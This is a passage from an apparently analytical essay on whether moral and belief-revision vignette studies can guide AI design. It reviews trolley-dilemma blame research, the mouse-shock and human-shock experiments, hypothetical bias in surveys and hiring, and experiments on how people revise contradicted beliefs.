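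When asked about blame, however, people in the three studies in Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for sacrificing one person, but blamed a human more for making the sacrifice. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reported similar judgments of robots in Japan and the United States. The thirteen later studies also found that people blame humans less for failing to act. So a manufacturer that relied on judgments of human bystanders could badly underestimate how angry people would be at a machine that failed to act.

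Outside this family of dilemmas, the evidence is mixed. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* cites research in which people judged an AI system less harshly than a human for breaking the same moral norm, and several studies in which they blamed artificial agents as much or more. It concludes that how people judge AI depends heavily on context. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about whom to rescue after an accident when doing nothing was not an option. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of a robot that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply want robots to save as many lives as possible.

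Allocation decisions may be another exception. Chen and Xie cite a study by Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff in which people were more likely to want fairness put ahead of total benefit when an AI system, rather than a human, was distributing something scarce. If this holds for kidneys, the public might give less weight to P5's reason for choosing Patient B, the extra years of life, when software makes the choice.

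Some people would rather machines didn't make moral decisions. The nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and war, and traced it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. Participants can't express this objection if a vignette only lets them choose what the machine should do. A question about men and women has the same fault if it doesn't offer equal treatment as an answer.

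Chen and Xie also tested whether judgments change when people consider the engineers who programmed the robot. A third group read about the same robot but was told that the company's engineers had programmed it, and 61.8% thought it permissible for the robot to divert the train. A fourth group judged the engineers themselves, and 62.9% thought it permissible to program the robot that way. Both shares were lower than for the robot alone, as were the shares who thought the robot should divert the train (68.3%) or the engineers should program it to (65.3%).

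| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The researchers registered this analysis in advance, which makes it more credible. But it is one experiment with one story, and some of the comparisons are borderline. The share of participants who thought the programmed robot should divert the train (68.3%) isn't reliably different from the share who thought the repairman should (73.1%). The effect needs to be replicated before anybody builds on it.

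Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a sacrifice in a single emergency but object to making it a standing rule. Or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision, and mentioning the engineers may remind them that somebody chose to let it. Participants' written comments give some support to the second explanation. Robots' lack of moral agency was the main theme for 7.6% of those who read about the robot alone and 12.4% of those who read that engineers had programmed it. The researchers sorted the comments with a language model and treat the result as tentative.

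The two explanations call for different responses from a developer. A different rule might satisfy people who dislike the standing rule, but no rule will satisfy people who dislike the delegation, and the developer might have to leave the decision to a person. A survey could separate the two explanations by adding a group that judges a company for giving its human repairmen the same written instruction. The Moral Machine can't separate them, because players were asked what the car should do and were never told that an engineer would have to decide this in advance.

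## Do answers to imagined cases match real choices?

Moral Machine players and P5, who chose Patient B over Patient A, were responding to imagined cases, so their choices hurt no one. If a developer wants a model to act as people would act, it matters whether people would choose the same way when someone could really be hurt.

### What an unbelievable story does to the answers

Bauman and colleagues think trolley problems lack all three kinds of realism they describe. They worry about the laughter they recorded because people treat funny situations as removed from real concerns. People who are enjoying themselves also tend to skip over unpleasant information, in this case the deaths.

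Students given trolley problems often doubt that a man's body could stop a train, or ask why the workers can't step off the track. Participants in a study by Bauman's team rated trolley problems as far less realistic than short scenarios about abortion and gay marriage. Researchers sometimes exclude participants who say they couldn't take the story seriously, but this doesn't solve the problem. Joshua Greene and colleagues excluded such participants in two studies, and the remaining participants' choices still depended on whether they believed the action would work as described.

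A demonstration by Bauman and colleagues provides evidence that these stories don't trigger the usual mental processes. On real moral questions, people with strong convictions feel uncomfortable around anyone who disagrees with them. Most participants found the trolley cases unrealistic, and among them strong convictions were not linked to this discomfort. The link was present among the minority who found the cases realistic, but that minority may have been unusual in other ways, so the demonstration doesn't prove that unrealistic details caused the difference. It does give researchers a reason to write about decisions people actually face, such as which employees to lay off or how to share scarce medical resources. By that standard, the kidney pair is a good vignette. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* reports that participants also found dilemmas taken from historical events more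 realistic and engaging than trolley-type cases.

People who laugh at a story may still act as they said they would. To find out whether they do, researchers have to stage the dilemma and observe what people choose.

### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a trolley-style dilemma at Ghent University in Belgium. They had 208 students rate ten imagined dilemmas online, and one to two weeks later 192 of them came to the lab, one at a time. Each student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. The machine never delivered any shocks, but the students learned this only afterwards.

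Another 83 students read a description of the same setup and said whether they would press the button to spare the five mice. Of these, 34% said they would not, whereas only 16% of the students in the lab did not press it.

With groups of this size, the 18-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 29 points. The groups also differed in more than the stakes. The students who imagined the case had just worked through ten other dilemmas, while the students in the lab had done so at least a week earlier.

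Students in the lab version also had doubts about whether the shock was real. Bostyn and colleagues asked them afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, and the average answer was 55%. Only 12 had been completely certain. Most had felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the skeptics didn't change the results. Still, the experiment compares choices about a certain shock in a story with choices about a shock that the typical student thought had about an even chance of happening.

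In Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018), Bostyn suggested that someone answering a hypothetical question can pick the most socially acceptable option because they won't have to live with the result. Vividness could also be part of the explanation. Bostyn and colleagues cite studies in which people in virtual reality were more willing to sacrifice one person than people who only read about the case. Nobody in a headset believes that a real person will die, so real stakes can't explain that difference, and they may not fully explain the difference with the mice either.

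### Can a person's answers predict what that person does?

The 16% and 34% are group rates, so they don't show whether a person's answers predict that same person's choices. A developer building a tool to reflect one doctor's values needs to know this about that doctor. The two groups could have pressed the button equally often even if no one's answers predicted what they personally would do.

Bostyn and colleagues checked whether students who approved of sacrifice in the ten imagined dilemmas were more likely to press the button. They measured the link with an odds ratio, which is 1 if there is no link and above 1 if students who approved more were more likely to press. It was 2.14 for the imagined mice, which is statistically significant, and 1.35 for the real ones, which is not. They concluded that answers to hypothetical dilemmas don't predict real behavior.

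Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt objected that one result can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. The way to find out is to compare them directly, and the published figures allow a rough version of that test. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the odds ratio, and the paper reports how many standard errors (SE) each logarithm lies from zero (2.17 and 0.83):

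Imagined: ln 2.14 = 0.76, so SE = 0.76 / 2.17 = 0.35

Real: ln 1.35 = 0.30, so SE = 0.30 / 0.83 = 0.36

Difference: 0.76 − 0.30 = 0.46, with SE = √(0.35² + 0.36²) = 0.50

The difference is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Evans and Brandt ran the comparison on the full data and also found no significant difference.

In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this and call their study "far from conclusive," but they blame the small size of the imagined group. They argue that the real group alone was large enough to have a 97% chance of revealing a link as strong as an odds ratio of 2.14. The published figures look less precise than that, because they are compatible with an odds ratio from about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real mice. That range includes both no link and the link found for the imagined mice.

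Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalyzed the data by subtracting each student's rating of one option from their rating of the other, which gave a single measure of which option the student preferred. The odds ratio for the real choice was 1.56, just short of significance. Bostyn and Roets reply that subtracting loses information, because a student who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as one who finds neither acceptable. That's true, but the lab also forced both students to pick one option, so the relative score seems a reasonable predictor.

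Plunkett and Greene also think the test rests on a misunderstanding of what trolley problems are for. Psychologists use them to expose conflicting processes inside one mind, by comparing cases such as the switch and the footbridge. Plunkett and Greene think faulting them for failing to predict behavior is like faulting an optical illusion for failing to measure eyesight. This is a good defense of the trolley problem as a tool of psychology, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to learn what people would do.

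The students' answers to the imagined dilemmas did predict how they felt about the real choice in the lab, though this finding has received less attention. Those who had approved of sacrifice on paper reported less doubt and less discomfort, and those of them who pressed the button did so faster. So the answers may be better at predicting how comfortable a person will be with a choice than which choice the person will make.

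### The gap can point either way

An earlier study by Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford, which used a different kind of harm, found that people were less ready to act in reality than in a story. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal instead of five others. More people said they would click than actually did. A developer therefore can't adjust for the difference by assuming that people are always readier to act in reality.

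| Would sacrifice one to spare five | Imagined | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian students, shocks to mice | 66% | 84% |
| British participants, children's meals | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese participants, children's meals | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets point out that the meals would not have existed without the experiment, so the children gained no matter what the participants chose. The children were also on another continent and would not eat or miss the meals for weeks, while the mice were in the room. Any of these differences might explain why the gaps point in opposite directions, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

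When their own money is involved, people seem to act more selfishly than their answers to imagined cases suggest. Bostyn and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Oriel FeldmanHall and others in which people were more willing to harm someone for profit in reality than they said they would be.

Colman, Gold and Pulford also object that the mouse experiment never measured moral judgment. The students who imagined the case said what they would do, not what was right. In another experiment, with children's meals, the team measured both judgment and behavior. Participants judged it more acceptable to click a switch than to drag a photo of one child into the path of the threat, as people usually do in the switch and footbridge cases. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they acted. A model trained on the judgments would therefore distinguish two cases that a model trained on the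 behavior might treat alike. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) describes earlier work in which the usual pattern of judgments also appeared in stories about lost jobs and damaged property, so the pattern is fairly robust, even though it may be a poor guide to action.

### Real shocks to people

Bostyn's group later replaced the mice with humans. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, covers two studies with 794 participants. Three people working with the researchers sat with electrodes on their wrists. If the participant did nothing, two of them would receive a painful but safe shock, which was real this time. To spare them, the participant had to walk up to the third person and press a button on that person's shoulder.

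Two weeks earlier, the participants had answered imagined dilemmas, including one about bombing a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. According to the paper's abstract, those answers "moderately predict" what people did. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for general readers, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest." This larger study found a link where the mouse study had not, which supports the critics who thought the earlier result was inconclusive.

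A weak link between two measurements can hide a stronger link between the things they measure. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, says that many studies in this area rely on a single answer and a single act, both of which contain a lot of error. Psychologists have a standard formula for the effect of such errors:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the act)

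Suppose the true correlation between answers and real choices is 0.5. The ten-dilemma questionnaire in the mouse study had a reliability of 0.86, where 1 would mean no random error. If a single button press has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.86 × 0.4), or about 0.29. Researchers would have to observe the same person making many real choices to learn whether answers are poor predictors or single choices are noisy.

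The participants made a second choice about the same three people, but only after watching the shocks from their first. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that the first choice did not predict the second. That can be true even though two-thirds of people repeated their choice. If four in five people choose a particular option in each round, and the two rounds are unrelated, then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of people will switch.

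This switching differs from the unstable answers in the kidney surveys because the facts had changed: some of the people in the chairs had already suffered. Most vignettes leave out this kind of history. Participants in the kidney surveys judged each pair of patients in isolation, but a hospital's system would make one allocation after another, and patients with no dependents might lose every time. If people care about how burdens add up, a model fitted to isolated choices will miss that concern. A survey could include this history by telling participants who received the last ten kidneys.

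The reasons people gave also cast doubt on the usual way of labeling answers. Researchers tend to call pressing the button utilitarian and doing nothing deontological, or based on a duty not to harm. One participant let the pair receive the shock because "they have each other," while the third person would have suffered alone. The standard label for that choice is deontological, although the participant's reason was about how much people suffer. Others said they wanted to leave the outcome to fate. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) object that the labels work only if people reason in just these two ways, each way always leads to the same choice, and nobody makes a mistake. A 50/50 split on a trolley problem might mean that half the participants were utilitarians, or that everyone was guessing. A developer can use the share who pressed, but should be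 wary of concluding from it that the public holds a particular moral theory.

The later study's use of human victims creates a further problem. In 2018, Bostyn and colleagues explained that they used mice because people would have to consent to the shocks, and voluntary victims would distort the dilemma. The later study has that distortion, since someone who shocks a volunteer may think the volunteer agreed to it, unlike the man on the trolley track.

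### Answers from four years earlier

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, avoided deception and pain by putting participants' money at stake instead. He recruited 301 people who had answered ordinary trolley problems online four to five years before. Each had a $1 bonus, and in 15 scenarios they chose whether a trolley would destroy the bonuses on the main track or those on a side track. Dickinson then picked scenarios and decision-makers at random and carried out those choices.

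People who had always minimized deaths in the old questionnaire were 13 percentage points more likely to minimize losses in all the relevant scenarios. The old answers still had some predictive value after so long, which is impressive. But half of those scenarios had an empty track, so minimizing losses in them required no sacrifice. Where there was money on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. The old answers may partly reflect how carefully people read the questions, since people who did well on a test of careful thinking were also more likely to minimize losses.

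Losing a dollar is much less serious than losing a life, and Dickinson acknowledges that the stakes were low. He also says the mouse research has "yielded mixed results," citing a 2025 replication by Bostyn's group. So far, a person's answers to imagined dilemmas seem to help predict what that person will do, but not well enough to replace observing their real choices.

### Votes, jobs and wetlands

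Some researchers have compared survey answers with decisions that people were making anyway. The most encouraging comparison, by Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, used secret ballots in Swiss towns, where residents voted on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Before each vote, the town sent out leaflets describing the applicants' age, sex, origin, education and other features. The researchers gave survey respondents similar descriptions and checked whether each feature influenced the answers as much as it had influenced the votes. The best survey design, which showed two applicants side by side, matched the effects in the votes to within 2 percentage points.

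This is strong evidence that a conjoint survey can recover real preferences, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The voters knew little about most applicants beyond what was in the leaflet, so the survey could reproduce almost all the information they had. They also voted in secret, so they had little reason to hide a prejudice at the ballot box that they would admit in an anonymous survey. The 2 points measure how well the survey captured the effect of each feature, not whether it would have predicted how many applicants the town accepted.

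Hiring studies have found a weaker match. The sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian sent young men posing as job applicants to employers in Milwaukee and surveyed the same employers by phone some months later. The survey described an applicant with a drug conviction who closely resembled one of the young men. About 62% of employers said they would be likely to hire him, whether the survey described him as white or black. In the earlier test, employers called back 17% of the white applicants with a criminal record and 5% of the black ones. The employers who said they were most willing to hire the applicant in the survey had been no more likely than the others to call applicants back.

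The survey and callback levels aren't strictly comparable, since an employer can be willing to hire someone and still prefer another applicant. It is harder to explain why the race gap was large in the callbacks but absent from the survey. In a German study reported in 2024, Andrea Forster and Martin Neugebauer sent about 3,000 fictitious applications to employers and later asked the same employers to rate nearly identical candidates. The survey results again corresponded poorly with what the employers had done.

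Economists have studied the problem longest, because they often need to put a value on things nobody sells. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting a wetland, for example, may ask households what they would pay. *Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies that measured both stated and actual payments. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, so someone who says they would pay $54 would typically pay $40. The average ratio was about 2.6, because a few studies found much larger gaps.

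Economists have developed ways to shrink the gap in their surveys, such as warning people about it beforehand or counting only those who say they are certain they would pay. Official guidance on such surveys draws on this research. Economists also know that people usually overstate what they would pay. But the studies with mice and meals suggest that nobody can yet say whether people overstate or understate their willingness to sacrifice one for many, so a developer has no correction to apply to answers about moral vignettes.

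### Is behavior the right thing to match?

Suppose a company is building software to screen job applicants and has both the callbacks and the survey answers from Milwaukee. Hardly anyone would want the software to learn from the callbacks, which favored white applicants by more than three to one. The better target is the standard that employers described in the survey, even though their answers committed them to nothing and they had failed to meet that standard in their actual decisions.

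A mismatch with behavior counts against a vignette only if the developer wants to match behavior. Behavior is one of three possible benchmarks, and they can easily give different results.

If the purpose is to forecast what people will do, their behavior is the right benchmark. A planner who wants to know how drivers will swerve, or how many Hungarians will donate their data, should distrust any survey that hasn't been checked against real behavior. The same applies if the goal is to align AI to revealed preferences.

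A developer who wants to align AI to people's values has more reason to ask which choices people endorse afterwards, when they know what happened and have had time to think. There is very little evidence on this. In Medical Xpress, Bostyn noted that the students who pressed the button often seemed apologetic about it in the debriefing. That might mean they thought they had done wrong, or only that they were sorry for the mouse. The researchers measured doubt and discomfort within minutes, and a person can feel terrible about a decision they would make again, as P14 expected to after allocating the kidney. Asking students a month later whether they had chosen rightly and would want others to choose the same way would be more informative than either their answers to the imagined case or their real choices.

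The third benchmark is what people accept from a machine. None of the shock experiments tested this, because a human always pressed the button. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argue that judgments matter even when they don't match behavior, since most people will hardly ever face such a choice but will often judge those who do. This applies even more to AI, because most people will never program a car or run a transplant list, but they will have opinions about the companies and hospitals that do. People judging a story are spectators, but that isn't a defect for this purpose, because they would be spectators in reality too.

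Spectators can still be wrong about how they would react. A person who approves of a car that saves the most lives may feel differently after one has killed a neighbor. To find out, researchers could adapt the shock experiment. They could ask participants to choose a rule for a machine that will direct real shocks in the next twenty sessions, show them the results, and ask whether they want to keep the rule. For harms too serious to stage, they could use virtual reality. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* lists driving dilemmas among the situations that virtual reality can simulate, but also mentions a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments that critics thought could traumatize its participants.

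### How often a car has to choose

There may be little real behavior to compare with answers to the Moral Machine, because its dilemmas hardly ever happen. The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues have argued since 2020 that such cases should not guide engineering or policy. A driverless car would face one only if it could not avoid hitting somebody, detected this in time, identified who was in each path, and still had enough control to choose between the paths. A car with that much warning and control can usually brake or steer clear. The researchers think engineers should concentrate on avoiding collisions in general and test whether cars show ordinary good sense on the road.

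Suppose that in every billion miles, a fleet has ten ordinary fatal crashes and meets one true dilemma, in which the right choice would save one additional life. Preventing one of the ten ordinary crashes would then save as many lives as making the right choice in the dilemma. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if dilemmas are much rarer than this, even a perfect survey about them would be of very little use to the manufacturer.

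The objection is convincing for crashes with two certain outcomes, but less so for the wider question of who should bear risk, which comes up on every trip. A self-driving car that gives a cyclist more room, for example, may move closer to oncoming traffic. Vignettes about small shifts in risk like this would be closer to real driving than vignettes about failed brakes, and researchers could compare the answers with how human drivers pass cyclists.

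The objection that imagined cases are rare doesn't apply to the kidney surveys, because somebody has to choose a recipient whenever an organ becomes available. Hospitals also keep records of who received past transplants. But those decisions mostly followed existing allocation rules, so the records show what the rules required rather than what P5 or anyone else would have chosen.

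## Judging a different kind of case: experiments on how people revise beliefs

Suppose someone believes that worried people find it difficult to concentrate and that Alice is worried. They then learn that Alice is concentrating well. They could decide that Alice isn't worried, that the rule about worried people is wrong, or that the rule has exceptions and Alice is one of them. Researchers call this *belief revision*, which means changing a set of beliefs to fit new information that contradicts it.

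Experiments on belief revision use short invented cases like this one, so they are vignette studies too. Some AI researchers have used participants' answers to recommend how AI systems should handle beliefs.

### What it means to give up as little as possible

Logic shows that the beliefs about Alice conflict, but it doesn't settle which one to give up. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, describes a database containing the statements that all European swans are white, that a bird caught in a trap is a swan, that the bird comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. Any of the four statements could be the false one, though few people would start by doubting that Sweden is in Europe.

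In 1985, Peter Gärdenfors, Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson published a theory of belief revision that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* calls dominant. The theory sets conditions for a rational revision. Roughly, the person should accept the new information, end up with beliefs that don't contradict each other, and keep as many old beliefs as possible. If several revisions would do, the person should give up the least *entrenched* beliefs, the ones they can most easily do without. The theory is strict about keeping beliefs. Under a much-debated condition called recovery, someone who stops believing that Alice is worried, and later believes it again, should get back every belief they started with.

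It isn't obvious which revision gives up less in Alice's case. Counting statements doesn't settle it, because dropping the rule and dropping the fact that Alice is worried each remove one statement.

We could instead count how many things about Alice change. At first she is worried and has difficulty concentrating, and then we learn that she has no difficulty concentrating. A person who drops the rule doesn't have to change anything else, but a person who keeps it must also decide that Alice isn't worried, so dropping the rule is the smaller change by this count. Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, point out that one family of formal theories would lead to dropping the rule for this reason.

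A third way is to ask how much information each statement carries, measured by how many possibilities it rules out. Alice may or may not be worried, and may or may not have difficulty concentrating, which makes four possibilities. "Alice is worried" rules out two of them. The rule, applied to Alice alone, rules out only one, that she is worried and concentrates well. Byrne and Walsh, in *Contradictions and Counterfactuals*, accordingly treat facts as more informative than rules. But a general rule covers many people. If it covers n people, then:

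share of possibilities the rule leaves open = (3/4)ⁿ

share of possibilities the fact about Alice leaves open = 1/2

With three people, the rule leaves only 42% of the possibilities open. It now carries more information than the fact, so dropping the fact loses less information. Whether people revise their beliefs "minimally" therefore depends on which measure the researcher picks.

### Three studies of surprising facts

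*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 62, 60 and 60 people recruited through the website Prolific. In the first, everyone read nine scenarios about everyday topics such as sugary drinks, loud music and struck matches. Each scenario gave one or two rules and a fact, then something surprising that participants had to accept as true. They were asked to explain the surprise, for instance why a character named Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate.

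The researchers coded an answer as a revision of the rule if it said that Alice had good ways of coping, and as a revision of the fact if it said that perhaps she wasn't worried. They called changes to the rule *non-minimal*, reasoning that rules contain more information than facts.

In the second study, new participants read the same scenarios along with an explanation taken from the first study. The explanation for Alice's scenario was that people with effective coping strategies may be able to concentrate despite their worry. Participants then said which statements they would keep, discard or alter.

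The third study replaced each general rule with several specific ones, such as "exam worry makes John lose concentration." Alice's scenario now had eight rules and two facts. This time, a revision was non-minimal if it changed more statements than the researchers thought consistency required. They thought it required one change in most scenarios and two in the most complex. On average, participants changed between 2.1 and 3.8 statements, depending on the type of scenario.

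| Study | What counted as non-minimal | Share of classified answers | Share if all unclassified answers were minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the surprise | Implying a change to a rule | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Revise after reading an explanation | Changing a rule, or more than two statements | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| Revise a list of specific statements | Changing more statements than necessary | 67.2% | 58.7% |

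Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that AI systems that model human reasoning or interact with people should accommodate such revisions, so that the systems "better align with human cognitive processes."

The researchers couldn't classify 11–13% of the answers, but the last column shows that most revisions would still be non-minimal even if all of those answers had been minimal. A bigger worry is that the unclassified answers in the third study included those of people who kept every statement. The researchers treated keeping every statement as inconsistent, but someone who takes the rule to mean that worry *usually* makes it hard to concentrate can do so without contradicting themselves.

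### Why the percentages are hard to interpret

Vasileiou and colleagues concede that a standard version of the classical theory allows a person to drop either the rule or the fact. So the 83.4% figure shows which of the two permitted revisions people prefer, not that they violate the theory.

An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, made the stronger claim that a minimal revision must reject the fact. But the paper also proposes a measure of belief change that gives the opposite result for Alice:

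change = (conclusions held only before or only after) / (all conclusions held before or after)

Before the surprise, a person concludes that Alice is worried and has difficulty concentrating. If they drop the rule, they conclude that she is worried and has no difficulty. Two of the three conclusions appear only before or only after the surprise, so the change is 0.67. If they keep the rule and drop the fact, they conclude that she isn't worried and has no difficulty. All four conclusions then appear only before or only after, so the change is 1. Dropping the rule is the larger change only if the person also believes that at least two other people are worried, but the scenario mentions only Alice.

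The wording of the first study's question probably also affected the answers. People usually answer a "why" question with a cause, and good coping strategies are a cause. The researchers inferred that participants who gave that answer had stopped believing the rule, but the participants didn't say so. One question was also wrong as printed. Participants read that sales had gone up but profits had not, then had to explain why *sales* had not gone up.

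In the second study, the explanations gave reasons to doubt the rule. According to the one about coping strategies, some worried people can concentrate. This contradicts a rule without exceptions but gives no reason to doubt that Alice is worried. Participants also learned that the explanation came from a trustworthy source. Anyone who accepted it had to change the rule or read it loosely, so for many participants no smaller change was possible. The 85.5% figure is mainly evidence that people use an explanation they have been told to trust.

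The second and third studies defined a minimal revision differently. Giving up only the contradicted rule counted as non-minimal in the second study but minimal in the third. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the drop to 67.2% in the third study came from people being more careful with specific statements.

Some of the extra changes in the third study were also sensible. If Alice stayed focused during her presentation because she copes well with worry, she will probably stay focused in an exam too. A participant who revised both rules about Alice was counted as changing more than necessary, although the explanation supports both changes. The explanation doesn't support changing the rules about John, since nothing suggests that he copes well. The number of changes therefore can't show whether a participant generalized sensibly or went too far.

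No other team appears to have repeated these experiments. The first study in the 2024 paper appears to use the same data as the 2025 paper, since both report 416 non-minimal answers out of 499. The 2024 paper's second study covered two of the three types of scenario and found 92.3% non-minimal revisions, close to the 88.7% in the 2025 paper for the same types. That is encouraging, but all of this work relies on a handful of similar scenarios.

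### Earlier experiments give mixed answers

Elio and Pelletier asked students about an alien planet whose rules they could have no prior opinions about. One problem had the same structure as Alice's, with a rule, a fact, and a discovery that contradicted the conclusion drawn from them. Only 14% of students gave up the fact. Two of the three answers involved giving up the rule, so random guesses would usually have done the same, but in a later experiment with only two answers, 82% still gave up the rule.

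*Belief Revision and Uncertain Reasoning* (Politzer and Carles, 2001) let students in Paris call a statement doubtful or false. They chose doubt 78% of the time and denial 17%. A second experiment varied how believable the rule was. One implausible rule said that a lecture would be canceled if a chair was missing, and its plausible counterpart said that the lecture would be canceled if the teacher was absent. Students then read that the condition was met but the lecture went ahead. Across four such pairs, they revised the implausible rules 91% of the time and the plausible ones 44%.

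In their 2025 studies, Vasileiou and colleagues say they chose rules as plausible as those in Politzer and Carles' plausible set, yet they report that more than 80% of revisions in the first study changed the rule. One likely reason is that the task asked people to explain a surprise, which prompts them to think of exceptions. Exceptions to these rules may also have been easier to find, because many things can stop a diet from working.

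Byrne and Walsh let 28 students in Dublin write their own revisions. For problems like Alice's, those who read ordinary factual rules revised the fact 41% of the time and the rule 33% of the time, a difference too small to mean much with so few students. The pattern reversed when the same information came in another order, so that students first learned that Alice was concentrating well, concluded that she wasn't worried, and then found out that she was. They then revised the rule 54% of the time and the fact 18% of the time, although both versions end with a worried Alice who concentrates well. Students who revised a rule reinterpreted it more often than they rejected it. One way they reinterpreted it was to say that something else must also be true.

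*Counterfactual Reasoning* (Revlin, Calvillo and Ballard, 2005) provides the clearest evidence on the other side. Students read that all of King William's knights had swords and that a certain knight served King William. They then had to suppose that this knight had a battle-ax and decide which statement to keep. Across all the problems, students kept the general statement 68% of the time on paper. Other students, who saw the knight as a Lego figure and could change it, kept the general statement 88% of the time. But these students were only pretending that something was true. It is easy to imagine that a knight with an ax serves another king, but someone who actually met one of King William's knights carrying an ax would learn something about the king's army.

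| Experiment, for problems like Alice's | Task | Revised the rule | Revised the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elio and Pelletier | Choose a new set of beliefs | 86% | 14% |
| Politzer and Carles, implausible rules | Choose what to doubt or deny | 91% | 9% |
| Politzer and Carles, plausible rules | Choose what to doubt or deny | 44% | 56% |
| Byrne and Walsh | Write a revision | 33% | 41% |
| Revlin and colleagues, on paper | Suppose something is true | 43% | 57% |
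| Vasileiou and colleagues, first study | Explain a surprise | 82% | 18% |

Across the experiments, people don't protect rules just because they are rules, and they often soften a belief instead of abandoning it. Whether they prefer to give up rules depends on the task and on how believable the rule is.

### When it is reasonable to give up the rule

Elio and Pelletier suggest that their students' choices were rational "from an empiricist viewpoint." If a rule is only a summary of what people have observed, it makes little sense to deny an observation to save the rule. They also think it is often better to add an exception to a rule than to trust the rule less in general, because a person who learns that the rule fails for people who cope well knows when to apply it in future.

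There is a good case for this, but it depends on how reliable the rule and the fact are. Suppose a report that Alice is worried has a 95% chance of being right. Suppose also that 20% of worried people concentrate well, compared with 90% of people who aren't worried. Then:

chance that Alice is worried and concentrates well = 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

chance that Alice isn't worried and concentrates well = 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

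Once we know that Alice is concentrating well, the chance that she is worried is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.045), or 81%, so it is better to keep the fact that she is worried and treat her as an exception to the rule. If only 1% of worried people concentrated well, the chance would be 17%, and it would be better to doubt the report that she is worried. The Paris students' answers fit this pattern, since they questioned implausible rules much more often than plausible ones. So people who change a rule after one surprise aren't necessarily making a mistake, even if a researcher codes the change as non-minimal.

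Other habits are harder to defend. In another of Elio and Pelletier's experiments, students first learned that A, B and C were all true. They then learned that either A was false and the other two were true, or A was true and the other two were false. The most popular answer, chosen by 46%, was that all three were uncertain. That answer discards the useful information that B and C are either both true or both false. Only 26% chose the answer that kept it.

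### Predicting, explaining and reasoning

An AI system could use these findings to predict what a user believes, to explain things to the user, or to revise its own beliefs. The evidence supports some of these uses much better than others.

The experiments give the most support to predicting how people will revise their beliefs. Suppose an assistant tells a shop owner that sales rose last month but profits didn't. To give useful advice, it needs to know whether the owner still believes the rule that higher sales bring higher profits. The experiments suggest that the assistant shouldn't assume the owner will keep the rule and doubt the sales figures. They also suggest that it should allow for the owner being unsure and consider how plausible the rule was to begin with.

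Vasileiou and Yeoh's method doesn't yet make such predictions. It adds the explanation to the user's beliefs, then removes statements so that the rest are consistent and still imply the surprising fact. In their example, a worried man named Charlie sleeps well, and the method could remove the belief that Charlie is worried, the rule that worried people have insomnia, or both. They don't specify how a person's existing beliefs and skepticism affect the choice. Because the method allows all three outcomes, it fits almost any answer. A developer would need to specify how it chooses, then test it on new people against a simpler method that changes as little as possible.

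The evidence about explanations is less direct. Some AI systems explain a plan by finding the smallest correction to the user's understanding of the situation that would make the plan sensible. Vasileiou and Yeoh argue that these systems may need to allow larger corrections. People in their studies found explanations easy to produce, and used the ones they received. But the second study had no comparison group that revised its beliefs without an explanation, and it didn't test whether anyone understood the situation better. It also can't show what people do with an explanation they have reason to distrust, because every explanation came with a recommendation.

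The extra changes in the third study suggest a test for developers. An assistant that explains why Alice can concentrate might add that this is no reason to expect the same of John. Researchers could check whether users who read the addition keep more of their accurate beliefs.

None of this shows that an AI system should revise its own beliefs as people do. Vasileiou and colleagues don't quite say that it should, since their advice is about systems that model people or interact with them. But "aligning with human reasoning" can easily come to mean reasoning like a human, and the claim that AI should do that would need a separate argument, just as it does with moral vignettes.

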